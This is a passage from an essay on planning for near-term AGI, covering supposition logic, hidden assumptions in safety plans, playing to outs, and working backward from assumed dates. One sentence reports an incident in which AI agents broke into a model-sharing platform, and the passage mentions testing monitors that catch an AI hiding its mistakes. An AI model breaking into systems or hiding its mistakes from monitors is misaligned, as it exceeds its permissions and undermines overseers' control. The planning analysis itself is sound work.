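Karnofsky admitted that the setup is unrealistic in an important way, since it implies a faster transition than he expected. If transformative AI is about a year off and the world still looks much like today's, the change must be extremely fast. He kept the assumption because one critical period is easier to think about than a long series of smaller decisions, and because an early arrival probably would involve a faster transition. He planned to ask afterwards how reality might differ.

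His main reservation was that people are arguably bad at reasoning from hypotheticals, and that most of the impressive things they know came from observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. But he thought the evidence against such reasoning was not very strong, partly because past futurists rarely did things that forecasters now recommend, such as giving numerical probabilities. He also thought that broad themes could be predictable even when details aren't, just as it is reasonable to predict a warmer climate in several decades but not rain on a given day in a few weeks. That comparison is generous to nearcasting, because climate predictions rest on well-tested physics and nobody has an equivalent theory of how AI companies and governments will behave.

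One reader objected that the name "nearcasting" gives the method undeserved credibility by likening it to nowcasting, which has a record of success and decent feedback that nearcasting lacks. The reader suggested "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, instead. The objection is fair. A nowcaster can compare an estimate made on the eve of an election with the result a day later, but if transformative AI doesn't arrive soon, nobody will ever find out whether Magma's plan would have worked. People can still reasonably make conditional plans, but a nearcast deserves only as much trust as its premises and the reasoning from them.

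### Learning that AGI is near, or inserting it into today's world

"AGI is near" and "the world is otherwise like today's" are separate assumptions, and they can conflict. Suppose the manager received a trustworthy letter from December 2028 saying that AGI had just arrived. She would revise other beliefs too, and might conclude that the AI companies are further ahead than they have admitted, that progress is about to speed up, and that governments will have little time to prepare. Or she could imagine today's world with an AGI added. Both approaches suppose that AGI comes soon, but they lead to different conclusions.

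Arló Costa's *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* quotes two questions that the philosopher James Joyce used to illustrate the difference. Was *Hamlet* written if Shakespeare did not write it? Yes, because the play exists, so somebody else must have written it. Would *Hamlet* have been written if Shakespeare had not written it? Probably not, because nobody else could have written it. The first question uses indicative supposition, which Joyce calls "matter-of-fact", and the second uses subjunctive.

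Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, give an example closer to planning. If we suppose that Richard Nixon *had* pressed the nuclear button, alone in his office, the likely result is a devastating war. If we instead make the indicative supposition that he *did in fact* press it, we keep the evidence that there was no war and revise our account of what happened, concluding that some failsafe must have stopped the launch.

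Ramsey's test uses indicative supposition to assess "if p, then q" by how likely q is given p, even when p is unlikely. Elementary logic courses instead teach that "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) points out that this reading makes every conditional with an unlikely first part likely to be true. The manager gave a doctoral grant a 90% chance of paying off too late if AGI arrives by the end of 2028. With a 25% chance of AGI by then, the textbook reading gives "if AGI arrives by then, the grant will pay off in time" a probability of 1 − 0.25 × 0.9, or 77.5%, mainly because AGI probably won't arrive by then. The manager needs the figure from Ramsey's test, which is 10%.

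*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson, 2021) describes how each kind of supposition changes a person's probabilities. The standard rule for indicative supposition is conditionalization, which discards the cases where p is false and scales up the rest in proportion. The standard rule for subjunctive supposition is imaging, which moves the probability of each case where p is false to the most similar case where p is true. Eva and colleagues compare this to learning that a "local miracle" has just made p true.

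Suppose the manager also wants to know whether AI progress will be fast, meaning that findings about today's models go out of date within a year. She thinks fast progress and early AGI tend to go together:

| Case | Her probability now | If she learns that AGI comes by the end of 2028 | If she inserts AGI and changes nothing else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, AGI by then | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
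| Fast progress, no AGI by then | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow progress, AGI by then | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Slow progress, no AGI by then | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

To get the third column, she moves the 0.10 to "fast progress, AGI by then" and the 0.65 to "slow progress, AGI by then", leaving the speed of progress unchanged. The probability of fast progress is 80% if she learns that AGI is coming, but 30% if she inserts it.

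She compares two short projects. One tests today's models in detail and scores 10 if progress is slow but 2 if it is fast. The other develops tests that will work on later models too, and scores 6 either way. If she learns that AGI is coming, the first project has an expected score of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6, so she should choose the second. If she inserts AGI, the first project has an expected score of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, so she would choose it instead.

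She should use the first calculation. She wants to know which project will do well if AGI arrives by the end of 2028, and she thinks progress in that world would probably be fast. The expected-value formula needs the same figure, because U(a, S) is the average value of an action across the ways S might be true. If she gave S a probability of 25% and used 7.6 instead of 3.6, she would overstate the project's overall expected value by one point.

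The manager's own choices need the other kind of supposition. Elstein and Williams follow Joyce in basing causal decision theory on it. To judge an action, a person supposes performing it and asks what would happen as a result. When the manager imagines cancelling the doctorates, she should hold the speed of AI progress fixed, because her decision won't affect it. So she should reason as if she had learned the date of AGI, and then ask what her action would change. A government that could delay AGI is the exception, since the date depends partly on what it does.

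Imagining AGI in today's world is also a good drill. A regulator might ask whether its present rules would be adequate if AGI appeared next week. The answer shows where the rules are weak, but the regulator shouldn't treat the scenario as a forecast of 2028.

The usual mistake is to update some background facts and freeze others without noticing. The manager might assume that AI progress speeds up at the companies, since otherwise AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2028, but that her grantees still have the AI tools of 2026. She would then allow six months for work that might take six weeks with the tools available by then. Planners who make this mistake can also choose, perhaps without meaning to, whichever version of each fact suits the plan they already wanted.

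To decide which beliefs to hold fixed, the manager can ask whether her reason for each one would survive the news that AGI is coming. Elstein and Williams illustrate this with the Romanovs. If the only evidence that anyone shot them is evidence that the Bolsheviks did, then assuming the Bolsheviks didn't shoot them doesn't commit us to thinking somebody else did. The fund's legal duty to publish its accounts doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, so the manager can keep assuming it. Her belief that junior analysts will cost the same in 2028 may rest entirely on the expectation that AI won't be able to do their work by then, so she may have to drop it.

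She shouldn't assume that people will know AGI is coming, either. Elstein and Williams note that someone can suppose both that p is true and that they don't believe it. In the Magma example, Karnofsky separately assumed that the company's leaders had good reason to expect transformative AI. If the manager wants to assume that other funders expected AGI, she has to add that to the premise too.

A person who is certain that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2028 can still do the exercise. The usual formula for conditional probability doesn't work here, because it divides by the probability of the assumption, which is zero for this person. Arló Costa describes an alternative that takes conditional probabilities as basic and so allows some suppositions with a probability of zero, though some facts are too firmly fixed for a person to suppose them away. Most sceptics don't need the alternative, since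 they would give AGI by 2028 at least a small chance.

### What earlier AI may change first

Someone who learned that AGI would arrive in December 2028 would also need to think about the months before it. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) argues that earlier AI systems may have changed the world a great deal by the time AGI appears. They might have put many people out of work, changed who holds political power, or become part of how institutions gather information and make decisions. Each of these changes would affect which preparations are useful. In Forethought's view, a plan that relies on current governments and levels of public concern is an implicit bet that AI will have modest effects until a sudden breakthrough.

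Forethought questions that bet because today's systems already seem close to ones that could cause large changes, technologies rarely improve in large jumps, and people can adopt a tool quickly once it is good enough. It also suspects that planners focus too much on AGI arriving in a familiar world because that world is easier to picture, though Karnofsky counted that ease as an advantage.

Lizka, one of the article's co-authors, put the risk more strongly in a forum post, writing that most preparation for advanced AI could be almost worthless if the familiar-world assumption is wrong. People might wish they had planned for enormous political will, for governments that can't cope, or for research projects that AI largely carries out. "Almost worthless" seems too strong for some of this work, since a secure computer system should be useful in either world. The description is more plausible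 for a plan that depends on one government office or committee still being in charge.

The manager can deal with this by adding a few dated changes to her premise, for example that by mid-2028 AI does most of the data analysis in the projects she funds. She could then redo the plan without them and see which decisions change. She should also date her baseline. "A world like today's" meant something different when Karnofsky wrote it in 2022, and a reader in 2028 won't know which year she meant.

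### How Google DeepMind states its assumptions

Shah and colleagues wrote out five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's technical approach to AGI safety, with the evidence for each and what it implies for their work:

| Assumption | Main evidence | What follows for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will keep using the current approach, which applies growing amounts of computing power and data to learning and search | Computing power for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, and no mature alternative looks as promising | Concentrate on methods that fit current AI development |
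| AI will not stop improving at the level of the best humans | The best chess program's rating reached 3643, against a human record of 2882, and AI systems are becoming more general | Use AI to help supervise AI, because people won't manage alone |
| The timeline is uncertain, and powerful AI by 2030 is plausible | Forecasts disagree widely, and technology is hard to forecast | Have safety measures that developers can apply quickly at any time |
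| AI could accelerate AI research | Some economic models allow extremely rapid growth | Use AI to speed up safety research as well |
| Capabilities will not jump far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them | Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, and average scores across many tests have been fairly predictable | Test methods as AI improves, and leave more distant capabilities for later |

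Shah and colleagues assume a broad range of plausible dates for AGI, including early ones, and aim for an "anytime" approach. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform human workers at every task by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Cotra moved her median for transformative AI from 2052 to 2040 in two years. In a review of 95 older predictions, Armstrong and Sotala couldn't tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts.

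Assuming that AGI *could* arrive by 2030 is different from assuming that it *will* arrive in 2030. A team that fixed the date at December 2030 could schedule a safety measure for that summer, but if the team only knows that AGI might arrive by then, it needs a measure it can use next month, even a rough one, and improve later. Shah and colleagues therefore leave slower, more fundamental research out of their plan, although they think it deserves investment because it might make AI safer in the long run.

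Shah and colleagues are similarly careful about acceleration. In a simple model where AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, software progress runs away if doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles the software's efficiency, which corresponds to a ratio, r, above 1. The study they rely on estimated r at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. In the study's other fields, the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. Shah and colleagues therefore assume only that runaway progress is plausible enough to prepare for.

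Preparing for runaway progress is consistent with assuming that there will be no large jumps, because jumps are measured against computing power, data and research effort rather than calendar time. If AI begins to do most of the research, the effort going into AI could multiply within months, and capabilities could rise just as quickly without breaking the assumption. This weakens one of Forethought's reasons for expecting a changed world before AGI. Even if capabilities rise smoothly with effort, the systems just short of AGI might exist for only a few weeks, too little time to change many institutions.

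Shah and colleagues also work out what would happen if their first assumption failed. If the current approach to building AI stalled, much of their research would become less relevant, but the danger it addresses would shrink too. If a new approach replaced the current one, the danger could remain while many of their plans no longer fit, and they would have to rethink those plans from the beginning.

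## Checking what else the plan assumes

The fund manager has stated her premise precisely, but any plan she draws from it will rely on other claims too. Suppose she decides to fund six-month projects that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour. For these to do any good before AGI arrives, she also needs the following to be true:

- The grantees can hire staff within two months.
- AI companies let outside researchers test their systems.
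- The results still apply to the systems of 2028.
- Someone at a leading company reads them in time.
- The company changes its plans because of them.

She thinks each condition is 70% likely, given that AGI arrives by the end of 2028 and that the conditions above it on the list hold. The probability that all five hold is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the plan works in only about a sixth of the early-AGI cases it is meant for. Her credence in an early AGI is 25%, so there is about a 4% chance that AGI comes early and the plan works.

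The manager has to estimate how likely each condition is assuming the earlier ones hold. If five claims are each 70% likely on their own, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from zero to 70%, and it reaches 70% only if the claims are always true or false together. A company that lets researchers test its systems is probably more willing than most to read what they find, so she should account for that when she estimates the fourth item.

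The hidden conditions also change her scores. She gave the short project a 10 if AGI arrives within two years. If it scores 10 only when all five conditions hold, and 1 otherwise, its average score is about 2.5. She would also have to rescore the mixed programme, since it includes some short projects. She can't rely on how plausible the plan feels, because people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than one of its parts, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

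*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* (Dickens, 2026) applies the same reasoning to Google's April 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues. Dickens counts eight conditions and argues that the plan fails if any of them does. Shah and colleagues stated some of these themselves, such as the absence of large jumps in capability. Others are easier to miss, such as the condition that Google will put enough computing power into safety research when it could use it more profitably. Dickens doesn't give probabilities, but eight independent conditions at 90% each would all hold only 43% of the time.

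This is a little harsh on the plan, since Dickens acknowledges that it has a second line of defence in case the first fails. If a condition the plan assumes doesn't hold, that can also reduce the danger, as Shah and colleagues noted about a stall in the current approach to building AI.

Dickens's remedy is to have several methods that rely on different conditions. If three methods each have a 70% chance of working, a plan that needs all three succeeds 34% of the time, but a plan that needs only one succeeds 97% of the time. Both figures assume that the methods fail independently, and the 97% is far too high if all three depend on the same company keeping its promises. As Dickens notes, the joint probability of the conditions matters more than their number. For example, a plan with ten conditions at 99% each is safer than a plan with one at 70%.

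### A plan for AGI by 2027

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, imagines a visit from an AI company that fully believes it will build AGI by 2027. The company promises to carry out his plan but won't accept a delay of more than three months, and Hobbhahn wanted to have the best possible plan ready. By AGI he roughly meant AI that can replace a top researcher at an AI company with no loss of capability. 2027 was his own median estimate. He asked people with later medians to treat AGI by then as at least 10% likely, which he thought was enough to require a plan.

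Hobbhahn also assumed that nobody is willing to stop racing, that safety research has no major breakthroughs, and that governance changes little. He called these assumptions conservative because he thought two or three years was too short to count on much progress. He was mainly trying to prevent the worst outcomes, so he wanted a minimal plan that didn't depend on good luck.

Cryptographers work in a similar way, as Buck Shlegeris explains in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021). When they design a way to send private messages, they assume an eavesdropper reads everything. They know this is usually false, but a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one, and the reverse may not be true.

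A pessimistic assumption of this kind doesn't belong in the multiplication, because the plan still works if it is false. A convenient assumption does belong there. To tell them apart, a planner can ask what would happen to the plan if each assumption turned out to be false. For Hobbhahn's, the answers might be:

| Assumption | What happens to the plan if it is false |
|---|---|
| The company accepts at most three months' delay | It still works, with more time to carry it out |
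| Nobody is willing to stop racing | It still works, but makes no use of a pause |
| Safety research has no major breakthroughs | It still works, with better tools |
| There are no major treaties, and no bigger laws in the US or UK | It mostly still works, but makes little use of what governments could do |
| AGI comes from the current technical paradigm | It might fail, because its tools suit current systems |
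| The company's leaders use their first AGI for safety research | It probably fails |
| No war forces the company to put its resources elsewhere | It might fail |

Hobbhahn called the fifth assumption conservative, but it is at least partly convenient, since a new paradigm could make today's tools useless. He listed the last two separately, as things he hoped would be true but wouldn't discuss. The plan's chances depend mostly on these three assumptions, and he didn't estimate how likely they are.

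He also admitted that the plan is inconsistent. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might also refuse to pay for other safety measures, including some that the plan requires. Perhaps 70% of AI companies would pay for them, but only 40% of those that refuse a longer delay. The planner needs to use the 40% figure because the plan assumes a company that refuses, and that pessimistic assumption can make it harder to justify optimism about the other measures.

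A commenter named Akash objected that Hobbhahn had written a plan for short timelines in which governments don't get involved. Akash thought this was a reasonable assumption, but pointed out that the plan therefore leaves out work that could get the US government involved or help it act well. A plan built around government would include demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities, briefings for senior officials, and proposals ready for when politicians become alarmed. Akash also thought the US government's response was hard to predict, because the government has sometimes changed course quickly, as when it passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see such a plan in more detail.

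The description isn't entirely fair, because Hobbhahn's scenario has the US government and military protecting the project from spies and hackers. But the objection is right that planning on pessimistic assumptions has a limit. It can show that a plan works without help, but not that the plan is the best one, since help might be available to someone who asked for it. Whether governments act depends partly on what people do now, so a planner who assumes they won't act can't see any value in persuading them.

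Planners can write several plans instead of one, as Greenblatt (2025) does for different levels of political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. In a table that Charbel Raphael posted for these plans, the most likely level has a probability of only 45%, so anyone who prepared for that level alone would be more likely than not to have the wrong plan.

### Comfortable worlds and real chances

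Convenient assumptions are most tempting when every realistic plan seems to fail. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy. Yudkowsky thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make advanced AI safe, and wanted people to keep improving the odds without pretending they were good. In the announcement, an imagined reader asks whether to act as if some clever scheme will work, since everyone will die otherwise. Yudkowsky answers no, because someone who reasons from a false premise is no longer planning for the real world.

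Yudkowsky worried that, in practice, people don't stop at one such premise. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they decide that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. Suppose each of these assumptions has a 20% chance of being right, given the ones before it. A plan that relies on one of them is preparing for a situation with a 20% chance of occurring. With two assumptions the chance falls to 4%, and with three to 0.8%. Yudkowsky thought that if there were ever a good argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could make only one, and that people who reason this way rarely keep count.

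He also thought such schemes usually do harm, because people who dismiss one objection by saying "otherwise we're doomed anyway" will dismiss the next one too, and because their schemes use up resources that others would need if something went unexpectedly well. Yudkowsky offered no data on how often people behave like this, but a planner can check for it by writing down each convenient assumption and its probability.

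Jeffrey Ladish replied with *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). Ladish agreed with most of the strategy but found the slogan depressing, and took a different one from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind and tries to limit the damage will almost always lose. A better player identifies the "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays as if one will come, even if it probably won't.

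This is sound in a card game because a narrow loss is no better than a heavy one, so the choice of play matters only if the card comes. Likewise, the mayor's choice between two evacuation routes mattered only if the volcano erupted.

Ladish didn't want people to stake everything on an unlikely scheme. He distinguished unlikely things that are comfortable to assume from things that must go right for humanity to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and he thought it reasonable to work on one of them even if the rest seem unlikely. For example, someone could design inspections for an AI treaty that countries will probably never sign. If they don't sign it, the designer has lost some time, but nobody else is worse off.

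The rule fails when an action does damage in the cases the planner has set aside. Suppose someone believes ordinary safety work has a 90% chance of failing. They have a drastic plan that would succeed 3% of the time if ordinary work was going to fail, but would ruin that work half the time if it was going to succeed. Ordinary work alone gives a 10% chance of survival, while the drastic plan gives 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 7.7%. Someone who assumes that ordinary work will fail compares 3% with zero and chooses the drastic plan, even though it lowers the overall chance of survival.

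Commenters on Ladish's post raised this danger. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways AI could turn out well. People who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter added that a bad plan can look rational if one assumes nobody else will find a better one, and that people can assume this without noticing, by failing to ask whether anyone will. Another said that one of the outs may be that things are going less badly than they seem, in which case it is usually better to play normally than to gamble on a particular card. Ladish replied that he didn't currently know of any outs, and was working on things an out might require.

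### How the same rule leads to opposite dates

Playing to your outs can favour planning for either early or late AGI, depending on how likely the planner thinks disaster is, because the same effort changes some probabilities more than others.

Yudkowsky explained why in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue about a company whose boss doesn't take security seriously. The odds are 1,000,000 to 1 against the company building a secure product. With a lot of tactful advice, an expert might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1, but the chance of success still rounds to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would have raised a 15% chance to 47%, but would have added less than one percentage point to a 99% chance.

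Effort therefore does the most good where success and failure are about equally likely. Shlegeris concludes that people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe, or P(doom), below 50% should work on cases worse than they expect, while people who put it above 50% should work on cases better than they expect.

*What timelines to act on* (Delaney, 2026) applies this to when AGI arrives. Early AGI is usually more dangerous because it leaves less time to prepare. Someone with a low P(doom) thinks most of the danger lies in unusually short timelines and should plan for those, which Delaney calls "firefighting". Someone with a very high P(doom) thinks humanity will survive only if AGI takes a long time, and "playing to your outs" means planning for long timelines.

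Suppose two planners both give early AGI a 30% chance and late AGI a 70% chance. Each can double the odds of survival in one of the two cases, but not in both:

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival if AGI is early | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of survival if AGI is late | 98% | 20% |
| Overall P(doom) | 13% | 86% |
| Overall gain from doubling the odds in the early case | 4.5 points | 0.3 points |
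| Overall gain from doubling the odds in the late case | 0.7 points | 9.3 points |

For the optimist, doubling the odds of survival in the early case raises the chance of survival from 60% to 75%. That case has a 30% probability, so the overall gain is 4.5 percentage points. The optimist should therefore plan for early AGI and the pessimist for late AGI, although they agree on how likely early AGI is. The example assumes that both planners can double the odds as easily in one case as in the other, which may be wrong if there is much less time in the early case. Delaney also notes that in theory people should compare expected values across all timelines.

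A person who says "we should plan for AGI within two years" may be giving a forecast, or may think that AGI will probably come later and be safe if it does. Someone who never plans for early AGI may still think it likely. One commenter on Hobbhahn's post suggested that some researchers who consider AI safety very hard have no short-timeline plan because they assume that everyone dies if AGI comes soon.

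Tsvi Benson-Tilsen openly plans on AGI arriving late because he sees more outs, or ways to succeed, in that case. He explains this in an *FAQ* (2026) on reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. He thinks making AGI safe is extremely hard and that there are few outs if it arrives within five years. He would rather help parents have much more intelligent children, who might one day solve the problem or find a way around it. He accepts that this would be almost useless if AGI came within 15 years.

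To show that the work is still worth doing, Benson-Tilsen supposes that AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, which gives a median of under 14 years. If the work made the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, it would help only if AGI would otherwise have arrived between those years. The probability of that is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the probability is about 1%. He argues that reducing the risk of extinction by even one percentage point is very valuable.

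The calculation accounts for AGI probably coming too soon for the work to help, but it assumes that the world becomes safe in year 40. That requires the technology to work, enough parents to use it, and their children to find an answer. These assumptions are convenient, so the calculation should include their probabilities. If each were 70% likely given the ones before it, the benefit would fall from about 5 percentage points to under 2.

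## Working back from the assumed date to decisions

The fund manager could plan by reading the applications on her desk and asking which of them would help if AGI were near. But the pile contains only what people happened to propose. A planner who works backwards starts from the assumed date, asks what must be in place by then, and only afterwards looks for projects that would achieve it. The procedure has five steps:

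1. Fix the date.
2. List what must be true by then.
3. Subtract the time each task needs, to find the latest day it can start.
4. Drop the tasks that can't finish in time and those that can wait until afterwards.
5. Rank the rest.

### An example with an 18-month deadline

The manager's main plan assumes AGI arrives in December 2028, but she also wants to try an earlier date. She chooses 1 June 2028, 18 months after 1 December 2026, and lists what she wants by then: evidence on whether monitoring tools can catch an AI system that hides its mistakes, a team of outside inspectors, a collection of AI-written research advice that experts have marked as good or bad, and a secure laboratory for testing dangerous systems. The fund's trustees have also asked for a history of its past grants.

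She has less than 18 months for the work itself. Signing a grant takes six weeks, and companies and regulators would need perhaps three months to act on the results before AGI arrives. The work therefore has to end by 1 March 2028. If she approves a project on 1 December 2026, the grantee has 13.5 months to do it.

| Task | Work needed | Latest date to approve it | Result by 1 March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
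| Test the monitoring tools | 4 months | Mid-September 2027 | Finished test |
| Train outside inspectors | 12 months | Mid-January 2027 | Trained team |
| Collect marked examples of AI advice | 30 months | Mid-July 2025 | 45% of the examples |
| Build a secure laboratory | 30 months | Mid-July 2025 | 45% of a building |
| Write a history of the fund's grants | 4 months | None | Not needed by then |

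She drops the laboratory, because 45% of a secure building isn't secure. She postpones the history, which would be just as useful in 2029. The collection has missed its starting date by more than a year too, but she keeps it because researchers can use the examples they have. She then ranks the three remaining tasks:

| Task | Cost by March 2028 | Value if ready in time | Chance of that | Expected value | Expected value per $100,000 |
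|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | $100,000 | 6 | 90% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Partial collection | $270,000 | 8 | 100% | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Inspectors | $300,000 | 12 | 60% | 7.2 | 2.4 |

With $400,000 to spend, she should fund the test and the collection, which together score 13.4. If she had dropped the collection because it can't be finished, she would have funded the test and the inspectors, which together score 12.6.

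The order in which she should start differs from the ranking. The test ranks highest, but she could approve it as late as September 2027, though that would leave no margin for delays. The collection should start immediately because it loses a month of examples for every month she waits. Training the inspectors is the most sensitive to delay, since the course would miss the deadline if it overran by more than six weeks.

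All these scores assume that AGI arrives on 1 June 2028. Postponing the history saves money only if AGI is also cheap enough to use for writing it in 2029.

### A plan for AGI in three years

Nikola Jurkovic published a much broader plan, *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, in December 2024. It defined AGI as a system that can do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. Jurkovic assumed a median date of 2027 and said the post would not argue for it. The advice drew on workshops with about 50 participants, though Jurkovic described it as mostly personal opinion.

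Jurkovic believed in the 2027 median, but readers could assess the post without sharing that belief. One reader who rejected the premise that long timelines are unlikely still called the post "fairly sane & sober" given that premise.

The plan began with a story:

| Time | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | AI assistants can do most two-hour software tasks |
| End of 2026 | AI agents do coding tasks that take several days, and the US government puts AI companies under oversight close to nationalisation |
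| Start of 2027 | AI agents make up most of the leading company's workforce, and its leaders mainly decide how to divide millions of them between kinds of work |
| End of 2027 | AGI arrives |
| End of 2028 | People can no longer contribute to the technical research |

Jurkovic then listed what humanity needed to survive but did not yet have. AI companies needed a plan for safely handing research over to AI agents, including which problems the agents would work on and how much computing power to reserve for safety. They also needed security good enough to stop governments from stealing their models. Countries needed a way to handle the tensions AGI would cause, which were the main reason Jurkovic put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at around 15%. If the US government was going to take control of the companies, it needed to do so at the right time, with a plan, and without driving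 out the safety experts.

This is the list needed for the second step, but Jurkovic didn't estimate how long each item would take, so readers can't subtract those times from the assumed date. If security against a hostile government takes five years to build, it will come too late, like the manager's laboratory, and the plan needs something weaker that companies could have in time.

The story also contains deadlines that come before AGI. Jurkovic expected political support for locking down the companies to peak in 2025 or 2026, so anyone drafting a plan for nationalisation had to finish by then. Researchers outside the companies would probably become irrelevant soon afterwards, because secrecy would cut them off from the latest systems. An outside researcher who believed the story had two years to have an effect, though AGI was three years away. The US government had not taken over the companies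 by early December 2026, so these researchers had longer than they did in the story. But the manager should still ask when companies will stop reading outside work, since that could be her real deadline.

### Which recommendations depended on the date

In February 2026, Jurkovic added a note moving the median to the end of 2029. The predictions for 2025 had been a bit too bullish, and AI had sped up research less than expected. In a later comment, Jurkovic no longer endorsed the original dates but thought the recommendations still held.

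The simplest way to check is to change the date and see which recommendations change with it:

| Recommendation in 2024 | Would it change if AGI were 20 years away? |
|---|---|
| Skip preparatory steps and try for the real goal now | Yes. A year spent gaining credentials is a third of three years but a twentieth of 20 |
| Work only on what must happen before AGI | Yes. People could finish far more in 20 years |
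| Invest with a near AGI date in mind | Yes |
| Join one of the few organisations with influence | Partly. There would be time to train first, and different organisations might matter |
| Become someone whom important people ask for advice | Partly. There would be time to build a reputation slowly |
| Avoid debt, drugs and unnecessary foreign contacts, so as to qualify for a security clearance | Only if the government also took control later |
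| Discount outside research by the chance that a company will use it | No |
| Make a plan, think through possible futures and stay healthy | No |

Jurkovic titled the list "Robustly good actions". The title fits the last two rows well, but someone who skipped a degree in 2024 was relying on the assumed date.

The recommendations could still hold after the February note partly because the note hardly changed how much time was left. The median was three years away when Jurkovic wrote the post, and the new median was nearly four years away in February 2026. A plan made by working backwards depends on the time remaining, so most of the advice would have been similar even though the date had moved two years. A reader who had planned specifically for the end of 2027 would have had more to change.

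In a note added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* on 17 November 2026, Jurkovic moved the median back to around the end of 2027, the date in the original post, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. That date is now only 13 months away. Someone who read the February note and began a two-year master's degree that autumn would graduate after the end of 2027.

### Planning with a year left

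On 13 November, a few days before that note, Jurkovic (2026) wrote in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that the median date for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown. This time Jurkovic argued for the date, mainly from a report on Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate.

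Jurkovic expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically in 2027. If the leading company then fails to make its systems safe, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. The deadline for acting is again earlier than the assumed date, because a pause that begins after superintelligence arrives is too late.

The priorities changed a good deal between the two posts:

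| Kind of work | With three years left | With one year left |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI down | Set up ways to pause in case companies can't show that their systems are safe | The main goal for people in non-technical work |
| Influencing the US government | Prepare for nationalisation | Lobby for a slowdown if a much worse incident occurs within six months |
| Influencing a state government | Not on the list | Lobby California for a law or executive order |
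| Work inside AI companies | Get hired there | Staff should give outside assessors access and time |
| Safety research | Find safe ways to hand research over to AI agents | Some people should continue, in case superintelligence does come soon |

Jurkovic uses "a much worse incident" to mean one about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models. Other technical work would prepare for a pause by measuring how fast AI is progressing, how much AI research is automated and how companies divide their computing power.

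A shorter horizon explains some of these changes. Getting hired, learning the work and gaining influence could easily take a year, so it makes sense to concentrate on people who already work at the companies. But in 2024 Jurkovic thought outsiders without money, connections or a reputation would have little influence, whereas the later post gives non-technical people three campaigns to choose from. A shorter horizon alone can't explain this shift, since less time ought to make outsiders less useful. Jurkovic's view of what outsiders can achieve in politics must also have changed, or perhaps the alternatives now look worse.

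Signing grants and putting results to use takes 4.5 months, a quarter of the manager's 18-month horizon. With 12 months left, she has 7.5 months for the work, which is enough for the monitoring test and a quarter of the collection, but not for training the inspectors. With six months left, she has only six weeks for the work, too little even for the four-month test. She might then do more good by signing grants in three days than by choosing better ones. Her premise held the six-week signing period fixed, so she would have to ask the trustees whether it can be shortened.

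### Where a belief becomes an assumption

Jurkovic thinks that most non-technical people in AI safety are working on things unlikely to produce results within a year, and that they should probably switch. This argument relies on a quite uncertain belief about the date, since a median of early 2028 leaves about a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives later, even without a slowdown. Jurkovic also doesn't think a pause is needed in every case where superintelligence arrives early.

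Suppose there is a 50% chance of superintelligence by early 2028, a 60% chance in that case that the leading company fails to make it safe, and a 50% chance that only a slowdown within the next year would then prevent catastrophe. The 6-to-12-month deadline would apply in 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 15%, of cases. That may be enough to justify urgent work. But once everybody uses the deadline to choose projects, they are assuming that it applies. Jurkovic marks this step by writing "If this is true" before listing the most promising approaches.

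In a comment on the 2024 post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic gave a median of mid-2029 for superintelligence, largely because of possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. None of these delays AI in the story, where progress continues at a similar pace under government control. People who planned from the story were therefore planning for a faster path than Jurkovic's median.

The later post's premise is compatible with the pause that the plan is meant to achieve, because Jurkovic forecasts what will happen *without* a slowdown.

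### Work that AI could finish

The 30-month collection survived the fourth step because each example is useful by itself, whereas a theory with its hard parts missing usually isn't. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued that people should sometimes start work on such a theory anyway, because AI might finish it.

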